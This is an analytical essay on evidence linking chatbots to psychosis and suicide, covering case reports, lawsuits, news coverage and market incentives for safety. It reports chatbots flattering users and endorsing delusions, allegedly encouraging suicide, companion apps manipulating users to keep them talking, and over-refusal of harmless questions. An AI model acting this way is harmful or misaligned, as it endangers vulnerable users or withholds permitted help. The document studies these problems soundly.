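Coincidence alone would produce many cases of psychosis among chatbot users. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 and found that 89% had used generative AI. If that figure held for all young Americans and AI had no effect on psychosis, about 89% of those who became psychotic would have used it. Some would also have confided in it. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and these are peak years for psychosis to begin.

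The number of psychosis cases that chatbots cause in a year is N × (R₁ − R₀), where N is the number of users, R₁ is their risk of becoming psychotic that year, and R₀ is what their risk would have been without chatbots. Suppose, using invented numbers, that R₀ is 3 in 10,000 and chatbots raise the risk by 5%. Among 800 million users, 240,000 would become psychotic anyway and another 12,000 because of chatbots. That would be a serious public health problem, but chatbots would have caused fewer than 1 in 20 of the cases, and a psychiatrist would have no sure way of telling which ones.

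Nobody can observe R₀ directly, because the same person can't both use a chatbot and not use it. Researchers have to compare different people, who may have had different risks to begin with. In the survey by Buck and Maheux, people who had used generative AI and people who never had scored almost the same on a questionnaire about early psychotic symptoms (13.9 and 13.1). But among users, 22% of high scorers used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of low scorers. Heavy use might bring on symptoms, but people with symptoms might also turn to chatbots because they are lonely or can't sleep.

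*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, has the same limitation. Among those aged 45 to 64, daily AI users had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression, but the survey can't show whether the AI use or the depression came first. Surveying people more than once helps with that. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters, at two points in time. It found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. A third factor, such as a bereavement, could still have caused both the companionship and the lower well-being.

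Individual cases sometimes show whether the illness or the heavy chatbot use came first. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages and avoided drinking water in case it would dissolve the messages. His doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. Six weeks later he had improved little and had begun to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. The heavy chatbot use can't have started his illness, although it may have made treatment harder.

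*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital with insomnia, confusion and delusions of grandeur. On her phone, they found thousands of messages with a chatbot going back three months. When she asked about past lives, the chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a low fever, a fast heartbeat and a week of cold symptoms, and doctors investigated extensively for a physical illness.

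Other cases involve drugs. PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* describes a 26-year-old woman in California who had never been psychotic before. She was taking prescribed stimulants and antidepressants and had a family history of mental health problems. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting influences on their patient, not the primary cause.

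Case reports like these can document that a chatbot endorsed a delusion while a patient was getting worse, but not how the patient would have fared without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that this kind of evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

Chat logs reveal more about the steps in between because they can show whether the user or the chatbot first introduced an idea. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from 19 users. Half of their conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a few must have been much longer. Around half the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. Researchers in California plan to compare patients' logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's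 *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. That would combine data that companies and hospitals usually hold separately.

The available evidence points more towards chatbots worsening illness than starting it in healthy people. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 patients and had brought on new symptoms in only three who were previously healthy. Seventeen were in their first psychotic episode, but they had not necessarily been well before it, since 24 of the 28 had a history of outpatient treatment and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. The raters made these judgments from clinical notes and agreed on 83% of them.

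Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a plausible mechanism in which a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and hallucinations. The experiments on flattery support only one step of this mechanism, in which sycophantic replies make people surer that they are right.

The timing of cases is weaker evidence. In the Vanderbilt study, clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, a period covering just over half of the study. Harms reported to the Human Line Project most often began between April and September 2025, and OpenAI had released its overly flattering update that April. Both patterns are consistent with sycophantic models causing harm. But chatbot use and press coverage were also growing quickly, and the coverage could have prompted patients to mention chatbots and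 clinicians to document them.

It isn't always clear whether something started an illness or worsened it. The head of psychiatry at Michigan Medicine says that psychosis often begins when someone with an underlying vulnerability goes through a triggering event, such as a romantic breakup or taking a strong drug for the first time. A chatbot that triggers an episode has contributed to it, even if something else might have set it off a year later. Some researchers choose terms that don't assume the chatbot was the cause. *An Echo Chamber of One* uses "AI-associated psychosis", and *Digital Adverse Events* argues that "AI-induced psychosis" implies more about causes than the evidence supports.

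### Benefits and the limits of trials

Chatbots may also prevent some people from getting worse. The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that therapy chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.40 standard deviations, a modest effect. Eight studies of anxiety found no significant benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app, among university students. Loneliness fell during the semester in both groups, but it fell faster among students with the app than among those without it.

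These products were built to support mental health, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. Much of the evidence that general chatbots and companions help people comes from users' own reports. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* notes that some suicidal users find chatbots helpful and that a small proportion of companion users say one prevented a suicide attempt. It also warns that feeling helped doesn't prove a chatbot is clinically safe, and that using chatbots may delay people in seeking professional help. But in *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit of 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, three said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after conversations in which they felt rejected or invalidated by a chatbot.

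A randomised trial can show cause and effect, because chance decides who gets a chatbot. But it needs a group that doesn't use one, and *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that a well-known trial of text and voice chatbots had no such group. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) did include one, assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to assessments alone. A trial like this can detect an average change in mood, but it is far too small to rule out the possibility that a chatbot improves the average user's mood while making a few people dangerously ill. If 60 people used ChatGPT and none became psychotic, the true rate could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three.

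Cohort studies, which follow users and non-users over time, can be larger. At the invented risk of 3 in 10,000 a year, researchers would need about 78,000 people in each group to detect a doubling of risk and about 21 million in each to detect a 5% increase, according to the same formula used to compare Models A and B. Even then, they would have to rule out the possibility that people who were already becoming ill had turned to chatbots.

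Studying people at high risk would keep the sample to a manageable size. If 3% of a group would become psychotic within a year anyway, researchers could detect a doubling of that rate with about 750 people in each comparison group. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* recommends a similar approach for suicide, such as following adolescents who have been in hospital with suicidal thoughts. Researchers would measure their chatbot use, symptoms and treatment often enough to see which changed first.

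## What do news reports show, and what do they leave out?

Cohort studies take years, so most people will hear about severe harms from the news long before one is finished. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) examined this coverage in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*. They searched Google News for articles published since November 2022, combining terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI companion" with terms such as "psychosis", "suicide" and "hospitalization". They screened the first 100 results of each search and kept articles in English or French about a specific case in which someone's mental health deteriorated around the time they used a chatbot. Of 214 articles, 71 qualified, covering 36 separate cases.

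### Mostly deaths, with little context

Of the 61 news articles with a clear outcome, 35 (57%) described a suicide and 12 (20%) a psychiatric hospitalisation. Deaths were more common in articles about minors (19 of 21) than in articles about adults (17 of 35).

These figures count articles, not people. The paper's abstract calls them "cases", but the 35 articles can't be about 35 different suicides, because there were only 36 cases in total and several had other outcomes. A death that ten outlets cover is counted ten times. If ten suicides got three articles each and 20 hospitalisations got one each, suicides would make up 60% of the articles but only a third of the cases.

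The search probably returned a disproportionate number of articles about deaths. Two of its five supplementary queries were "ChatGPT suicide" and "character AI suicide", and none mentioned emotional dependence or damaged relationships. The articles in the review, mostly from the United States, date from 16 September 2025 to 19 January 2026. The oldest appeared three weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, so the search also seems to have missed early coverage.

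Many articles left out details that a reader would need to judge the chatbot's part in what happened. Of the 71 articles, 38 gave no clear information about whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only four acknowledged that something other than the chatbot might explain the outcome. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles coded for evidence, and police or medical documents were the main evidence in one.

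The articles also said little about safeguards. Thirty-one either mentioned none or didn't specify any, and others referred to "safety updates" without explaining how they worked. Readers of such articles can't tell whether the chatbot repeatedly suggested a helpline or never reacted. Repeated suggestions would suggest that the safeguard was too weak, while no reaction would suggest that it was missing or had failed to detect the danger.

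Reporters worded their claims fairly carefully. "Alleged" was the main causal term in 33 of 61 articles, and "caused" in only five. But 45 of the 61 presented the AI's behaviour as the main cause. In an article republished by Stuff (2026), members of the review team said the media often do this "despite limited supporting evidence".

Reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, are very different from the news reports. Morrin and colleagues found delusions in 55% of the 185 reports sent to the group. Eleven (6%) mentioned suicidal thoughts and four (2%) mentioned a suicide. Neither collection is a random sample, and a support group may attract more people recovering from delusions than bereaved parents. Still, the two collections differ so much that neither can be trusted to show what a typical harm looks like.

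### How a private conversation becomes public

Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, used ChatGPT for schoolwork and to explore questions about faith, and that his family never worried about it. He died by suicide in April 2026, leaving a video that made his father suspect something was wrong. Lebanese police investigated his devices, but the family heard nothing for three months. His father eventually reached lawyers in the United States, who sued OpenAI in October.

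The complaint alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, says he had no history of mental health problems. Its press release included a quotation from his father and a link to the full complaint, so journalists didn't have to find the family or obtain the chat logs themselves.

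The story would probably have stayed private if Mathias had deleted his conversations or his father had not found a lawyer abroad. An example with invented figures shows how such obstacles can distort the news. Each percentage is the chance of passing that step after passing the ones above it.

| Step | After a death | After a severe harm without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the conversations and suspects the chatbot | 50% | 10% |
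| That person contacts a lawyer | 20% | 10% |
| The lawyer files a complaint | 50% | 20% |
| A news outlet covers it | 80% | 40% |
| All four | 4% | 0.08% |

If there were 100 deaths and 1,000 severe nonfatal harms, four of the deaths would reach the news, but only about one of the other harms. Deaths would make up about 83% of reported cases and 9% of all cases.

Survivors sometimes reach court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion describing eight early suits against OpenAI, five of them over deaths. Two of the plaintiffs who sued in October, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say ChatGPT manipulated them for months until they became psychotic. A man with bipolar disorder alleges ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion,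 Self-Harm*.

These plaintiffs concluded that a chatbot had harmed them and were well enough to sue. The man with the licence plates can't reach that conclusion while he still believes in the pattern. His sister may suspect that something is wrong, but she can't read his conversations.

### The lawsuits so far

Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025, about four months after their 16-year-old son's death. According to PolitiFact, they say ChatGPT served as his "suicide coach", and they blame the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Seven more suits followed in November, and the Adams estate filed another in December.

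At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI to be coordinated so that the courts could handle shared evidence and legal questions together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives the figure of 13, while The Volokh Conspiracy counts 12. There were 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News.

States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June, and eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Around the time of Florida's suit, Stan (2026) reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that the chatbot company Character.AI had settled claims against it. A settlement can end a case before a court decides what caused the harm.

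Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. Their examples of harm include encouraging delusions, failing to discourage suicide and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also argue that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety through means including its non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge to put more computing power into safety research, and the age rating of its app. If they are right, OpenAI misled the public with visible signs of safety that have nothing to do with refusals.

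All these claims are allegations. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep doing so, according to Arab News' *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). In the San Francisco cases, the company argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would shield it from the stricter standards of product liability law.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of harm. The eight states share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations. The growth from about a dozen coordinated cases to 33 is also hard to interpret, because the public count depends on both the number of harms and the share that become public. Suppose harms fall from 1,000 to 500 in some period, while publicity raises the share that become public from 5% to 15% because more families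 think to check a phone and more lawyers take such cases. The public count would rise from 50 to 75.

The lawsuits also cover harms that the media review excluded because they were not psychiatric. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication before she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

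### How refusals become news

Reporters can cover refusals without waiting for a bereaved family or a lawyer to come forward. Claburn's report on the harmless questions that Claude Fable 5 had blocked came out soon after the model's release in June 2026. In the Habib case, about six months passed between the death and the complaint.

Reporters can also compare refusals across chatbots. An August article in Fortune (2025) covered both the Raine suit and a study of chatbots' answers to questions about suicide. Google's Gemini was the least likely to answer, even when asked for basic medical statistics. McBain, one of the researchers, thought Google might have "gone overboard" with its guardrails. His co-author Ateev Mehrotra warned against refusing every question that contains the word "suicide".

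An editor could evidently cover both refusals and severe harm, but readers got different evidence about each. They could compare how several chatbots responded to the same questions, but for severe harm they had only one family's allegations about one chatbot, with nothing to show whether a competitor would have done better. The study that compared the chatbots didn't rate the quality of their answers, so it could show which one answered least often, but not which was safest.

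Chung and colleagues reviewed only stories about harm, so their work can't show whether refusals get more coverage than harms. The Fable 5 complaints coincided with a product launch, when reporters were already paying attention to the model. An unnecessary refusal by a less famous chatbot might get no coverage at all.

### Databases built from news

The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD collect published reports of harm from AI. They make individual cases easier to find and help researchers learn what kinds of failure have occurred. But their counts depend on what news outlets choose to cover.

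The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* records OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence each week. The estimates involve more than a million people, but the database lists them as one incident with four reports. The death of a 16-year-old in April 2025, which the editors list as a similar incident, has eight reports.

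Counting incidents gives the two entries equal weight, and counting reports gives the single death twice as much weight as the other. Counting the entry based on OpenAI's figures as a million incidents would be no better, because OpenAI was estimating distress signals, not injuries caused by ChatGPT. That entry records a prevalence estimate rather than an event, and its date, 27 October 2025, is the day OpenAI published the figures.

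The database's incident count can also understate repeated harms. If a new case has the same causes, harms and AI system as a known one, editors can group it under the earlier incident as a "variant" instead of listing it separately. A hundred people with similar delusions could therefore add little or nothing to the count. But variants don't need to have been reported elsewhere, so in principle the database can include harms that never reached the news.

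The OECD monitor uses AI to label news articles. One of its entries, *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms Among Minors, Prompting Industry Response*, combines eight articles from 31 October 2025. According to the monitor's labels, only four of them describe an incident, and one of those is a reprint of another. Of the other four, three describe improvements to ChatGPT and one covers a warning from OpenAI's chief executive not to share personal data with the chatbot.

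All eight articles appeared within days of OpenAI's announcement about users in distress. A count of such articles over time would peak in late October 2025 even if nobody had come to harm that week. Mandatory reports to governments could make counts of harm less dependent on news coverage, provided that someone recognised the harm.

### Do severe harms still go unnoticed?

By 2026, politicians had noticed severe harms from chatbots. US state legislatures introduced about 100 chatbot bills that year, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). The report credits journalism and academic research with revealing the risks, including delusional spirals and suicide.

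YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* reports that 43% of Americans were very concerned about this possibility in spring 2026, up from 35% in June 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 29% to 45%. The 2026 survey's overall margin of error is about four points. If the earlier survey was about as precise, sampling error alone would rarely produce an eight-point difference, so the overall increase is probably real.

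The Raine suit and most of the later publicity came between the two surveys, which is consistent with news coverage raising concern. Chatbots were also spreading quickly, and Americans were worried about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that more adults expected AI to affect them and society negatively than positively. Personal experience can't explain most of the concern, because only 6% of YouGov's respondents had used AI for therapy and another 7% knew someone who had.

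*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey that asked 3,488 American adults whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support.

| Effect on people who use chatbots for support | With loneliness | With depression | With stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hurt them | 39% | 36% | 29% |
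| Mostly help them | 19% | 17% | 22% |
| Neither | 14% | 14% | 18% |
| Unsure | 27% | 33% | 31% |

Adults under 30 were more likely than those over 64 to say that chatbots hurt people with depression (41% compared with 32%), even though younger adults use chatbots for emotional support more often. This seems to contradict the prediction that regular users worry less, but nearly half of the older group was unsure. Among people who chose either "hurt" or "help", 64% of the younger group and 80% of the older group chose "hurt". That is closer to the prediction, although age is only a rough proxy for chatbot use.

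These surveys are strong evidence that the public doesn't ignore mental health risks from chatbots, but they don't show that people overestimate those risks. Someone can be very concerned about an outcome while correctly believing that it is rare, as a parent can be about a child drowning. To test for overestimation, a survey would have to ask for a number, such as how many of every million users become psychotic each year because of a chatbot. Researchers would then need to compare the answers with the true figure, which nobody has.

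The Danish psychiatric records contained more patients with worsened delusions than patients with suicidal thoughts or questions about self-injury, although a news reader may imagine the typical harm as a teenager's suicide. Psychologists also mention less dramatic problems. In an American Psychological Association survey, summarised in Health Populi's *Most psychologists say their patients use AI for mental health support* (2026), a third were concerned about patients becoming dependent on a chatbot, a quarter were concerned about unhealthy communication with one, and only 15% mentioned distorted thinking or delusions.

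Milder harms are unlikely to become public through the courts. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who talked to a neutral one. A lawyer would have little reason to take such a case, and a reporter would struggle to identify a victim, because nobody can tell which participants would have been happier with the other chatbot. If the effect also occurs outside the experiment, it could involve far more people than the 36 cases in the media review.

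Press coverage also helps little in deciding which chatbot is safer. ChatGPT featured in 72% of the articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed and in 68% of the reports to the Human Line Project. Its share of all generative AI traffic was similar, at about 71% according to PolitiFact, so it would get roughly that share of the coverage even if every chatbot were equally harmful per visit and equally likely to make the news. A rival with twice ChatGPT's rate of severe harm but a twentieth of its users would produce only a tenth as many cases.

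## Do buyers, rankings and investors reward safety they cannot observe?

A parent or a purchasing manager can't learn from news coverage which chatbot is less likely to contribute to a severe harm. If they can't find out any other way, a company that spends money on reducing that risk may earn nothing from it. George Akerlof described the general problem in his 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'", which used second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can ruin a market.

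In Akerlof's main example, each car has a quality q, spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at q and a buyer values it at 1.5q, so every car would change hands if buyers could see its quality. But buyers see only the price, p. Owners will sell only if q is below p, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is less than the price. This is true at any price, so nobody trades.

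Chatbot companies choose how safe to make their products. Suppose reducing severe harm costs a company $2 per subscriber, and subscribers would pay $5 extra for it if they could verify it. If they can't, the most extra they will pay is $5 multiplied by the share of companies they think have done the work. Each company gets that premium whether or not it has done the work, and saves $2 per subscriber by skipping it. Subscribers who realise this will pay nothing extra, so the work doesn't get done even though both sides would gain from it.

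In Akerlof's model of the used-car market, sellers know which cars are bad. A chatbot company usually can't trace what happens to its users, so even an honest company may be unable to tell buyers its rate of severe harm because it doesn't know the rate itself.

### Quality that buyers can't check

By 1973, economists distinguished *search* qualities, which buyers can check before buying, from *experience* qualities, which become clear in use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's "Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud," published that year, added *credence* qualities, which buyers can't judge even after use. One of its examples is the removal of an appendix, after which a patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased.

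| Part of a chatbot's safety | When can a user judge it? | Kind of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it has parental controls | Before paying | Search |
| Over-refusal | Within days or weeks | Experience |
| Heavy flattery | After a few conversations | Experience |
| Subtle flattery | Perhaps never, because the advice seems good | Credence |
| Rate of severe harm | Never from personal use | Credence |
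| Help it gives to attackers | Never from personal use | Credence |

A very large customer might be able to judge more. If 50,000 employees each had one conversation a day on 250 days a year, their employer would have 12.5 million conversations to draw on. At the invented rates used earlier, it would expect about one severe harm a year with Model A and 12 or 13 with Model B. That difference could be enough to tell the models apart, but only if the employer heard about the harms and if conversations at work were as risky as private ones, which is doubtful.

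Better information would not solve the problem in the last row. Even a customer who knew exactly how much a chatbot helps attackers would have little selfish reason to pay for a stricter one, since most of the victims would be strangers. A chatbot's flattery can also harm people other than the user, as it allegedly did in the Greenwich case.

Akerlof suggested that guarantees, brand names and licences can help markets work when buyers cannot observe quality. Liability, reputation and independent ratings could help in a similar way with chatbots, but they all depend on someone eventually observing the harm.

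### What a refusal costs

Customers can see refusals, and there is good evidence that many dislike them. On Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. These votes are used to rank the models publicly. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand to train a classifier, which matched his labels on 88% of the replies held back for testing.

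| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal on technical grounds | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Some of the ties and wins came from contests in which the other model also refused. Against an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won only 4% of the time and an answer with an ethical disclaimer won 27%. This fits the experiments in which people preferred partial compliance to a refusal.

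Models refuse different prompts from the ones they answer, so the difference between 36% and 8% is not necessarily the effect of refusing. Pasch ran a regression that controlled for which models were competing and for features of their replies, such as length. The estimated penalty grew to about 37 percentage points, but the regression did not directly control for the user's request.

About 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals had not triggered OpenAI's moderation tool. Many were harmless or ambiguous, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of the time when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not, so voters were slightly more forgiving if the request looked dangerous. But only the person who made the request votes. Someone who asks how to hack a computer may well prefer the answer that helps, even if it harms the computer's owner.

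Ethical refusals made up only 2.66% of replies, so their effect on a model's ranking may be modest. If each one lowers the chance of winning by 28 percentage points, a model that refuses at that rate would lose about 0.7 points from its overall win rate. A model that refused 10% of prompts would lose 2.8 points, which could matter in a close contest.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, use votes from the same website to study competition. They fit a discrete choice model, which estimates from people's choices how much they value different features of the options. Proprietary models give better answers than open-source ones and have larger market shares, but they also refuse more often. These refusals let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky prompts.

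In an invented example, a strong proprietary model wins 70% of users on ordinary prompts, but only 40% on risky prompts because it refuses many of them. If a tenth of prompts are risky, its overall share is 67%. If every model had to refuse the same requests, its share might return to 70%. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that uniform rules could increase market concentration in this way.

The market shares in this analysis are based on votes rather than sales, so they leave out price, habit and whether an employer has already paid for a chatbot. The analysis still shows a problem with judging a company by its refusals. A user who is turned away may get the same answer from a competitor, in which case the company has lost a customer without preventing any harm.

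### The same prompt, refused and answered

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tries to separate the effect of a refusal from that of the prompt that provoked it. The method relies on variation between responses. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request in one conversation and grant it in another. One set of GPT-4 conversations contains ten identical requests for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*. In the requested episode, the heroine hypnotises her cousin with "powers of Hell". The model refused nine times and complied once.

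Kireyev took two public collections of chatbot conversations and used other models to identify which first replies were refusals. The analysis covered only prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. Software turned the content of each prompt into 1,024 numbers, which made it possible to compare refusals with answers to very similar prompts. The outcome was whether the user sent another message. Kireyev estimated

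τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

where T is 1 if the model refused, and Y(1) and Y(0) are 1 if the user would continue after a refusal or after an answer. The formula gives the average effect among conversations in which the model did refuse. Nobody can see what those users would have done after an answer, so the method estimates it from similar prompts that the model answered.

This method works only if, among similar prompts, nothing else that affects whether users continue also affects whether the model refuses. For example, some users include wording meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. If the software misses that wording, a difference between persistent and casual users could be mistaken for an effect of refusing. The method also requires prompts that the model might either refuse or answer. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts in its sample, often so predictably that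 Kireyev couldn't get a precise estimate.

The study covers 15 models in 19 combinations of model and dataset, 13 of which gave precise results. In seven of the 13, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Adjusting for the prompts changed the estimates substantially in some cases. Users of Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted estimate was 3 points and not statistically significant.

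The loss also varied between versions of the same model. It was 17 points for GPT-4 from March 2023, 13 for the version from November 2023 and 10 for the one from January 2024. For GPT-4.1-mini, the newest model in the study, it was only 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 0.3. All of these models are old by late 2026 standards, and the people who used them on research websites were probably more interested in testing chatbots than ordinary customers are, so the results are better evidence that refusals can drive users away than that they do so today.

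Users can send another message without being satisfied. In one set of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out the opposite. When they did continue after a refusal, 78% of their messages repeated or escalated the request. Continuing can also be part of the harm. By this measure, every evening the man with the licence plates kept the conversation going would count as a success. Kireyev cites experiments in which companion apps kept people talking by answering their goodbyes with emotional manipulation, and warns against using *RAW* to optimise for engagement alone.

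### Do buyers and insurers care about severe harm?

People can dislike refusals and still want the chatbot that is least likely to hurt their child. The voters and users in these studies could not choose on that basis, because nobody showed them how often each model contributed to severe harm.

Some corporate buyers may care about safety. Gioino (2026) writes in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured companies that its models are less risky than competitors'. But the article gives no purchasing figures, and the buyers might have chosen Anthropic for its models' abilities. Even if safety persuaded them, they were responding to the company's reputation rather than to a known rate of severe harm.

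One large customer publicly punished a company for limiting how its models could be used. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates AI companies, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered commanders to remove its products within 180 days. The Pentagon could see these restrictions before it signed anything, so the case is weak evidence of how customers respond to a hidden risk of psychosis.

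A better test would be to offer purchasing managers two similar models with different, independently checked rates of severe harm and measure how much more they would pay for the safer one. Researchers could also examine tenders and contracts to see whether buyers ask for these rates and what happens when a supplier can't provide them.

Insurers have a more direct financial interest in safety, because they may have to pay for harm that a customer never sees. In the earlier example, A contributes to 3,650 severe harms a year among 100 million users and B to 36,500. If 1% of these lead to payments averaging $5 million, the expected annual cost is about $1.83 per user for A and $18.25 for B. An insurer that knew this would charge B's developer about ten times as much, which could affect the prices paid even by customers who knew nothing about the harm.

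An insurer that didn't know the rates might charge both developers the same or exclude chatbot injuries from its policies, and neither would reward A. To learn anything about safety from a premium, a buyer would also need to know what the policy covers and whether the insurer based the price on evidence about harm or just on the company's size.

### Can share prices reveal hidden harm?

Researchers often use event studies to measure how investors react to news. They estimate how a company's share price would have moved without the news, usually from the movement of the whole market, and subtract that estimate from the actual change. The sum of these differences over several days is the cumulative abnormal return.

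*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) applies this method to five American firms and reports an average short-term loss of 21.04%. The wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. With only five firms, one company's unrelated bad news could explain much of the average. Even studies of cyberattacks that used hundreds of incidents disagree about whether the average loss differs from zero. Firms with AI incidents also had lower cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than others, so they may have been in trouble already. Banks that use AI are also not a good guide to how investors treat companies that develop chatbots.

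A large chatbot developer's share price might reveal almost nothing about harms even if investors reacted to them perfectly. For example, if a company is worth $3 trillion and investors expect a death linked to its chatbot to cost it $500 million in damages and lost business, its shares should fall by about 0.017%. If the shares typically move by 1.5% a day, their ordinary movements over three days would have a standard deviation of about 2.6%. A researcher would need around 190,000 similar deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. The effect of a scandal that threatened the whole business would be much easier to detect, but would reveal little about how investors treat less prominent cases.

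Investors could learn about harms from securities filings before they reach the news. Public companies in the United States have to describe the main risks to their business. But a general warning that a chatbot might injure someone doesn't help investors compare developers, because careful and careless companies have equal reason to include one. Figures for pending claims, money set aside to pay them, or measured rates of harm would be more useful.

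### Liability and reputation

Liability can give a company a reason to prevent harm that its customers don't notice, but the size of that incentive depends on how often the company has to pay. If a severe harm costs the victims $10 million and the company fully compensates them in one case in 100, its expected cost is $100,000 per harm. A $200,000 safeguard that prevented one such harm would save victims far more than it cost, but the company would lose money by adding it. In theory, courts could correct this by making the company pay 100 times the damage in the cases that succeed.

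The incentive also varies by type of harm. In the earlier invented example of how harms reach the news, 4% of deaths became public, compared with 0.08% of severe nonfatal harms. If the same percentages of cases led to compensation, and every payout were the same size, a company would have 50 times as much financial reason to prevent a death as to prevent a nonfatal psychotic episode.

Consumer protection law may avoid part of this problem, because it can punish false assurances without tracing an injury to a particular conversation. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million in penalties. The Future of Life Institute lists the verdict in its evidence on Meta, although the case was about the company's platforms generally and Meta had tried to keep mention of AI chatbots out of the trial.

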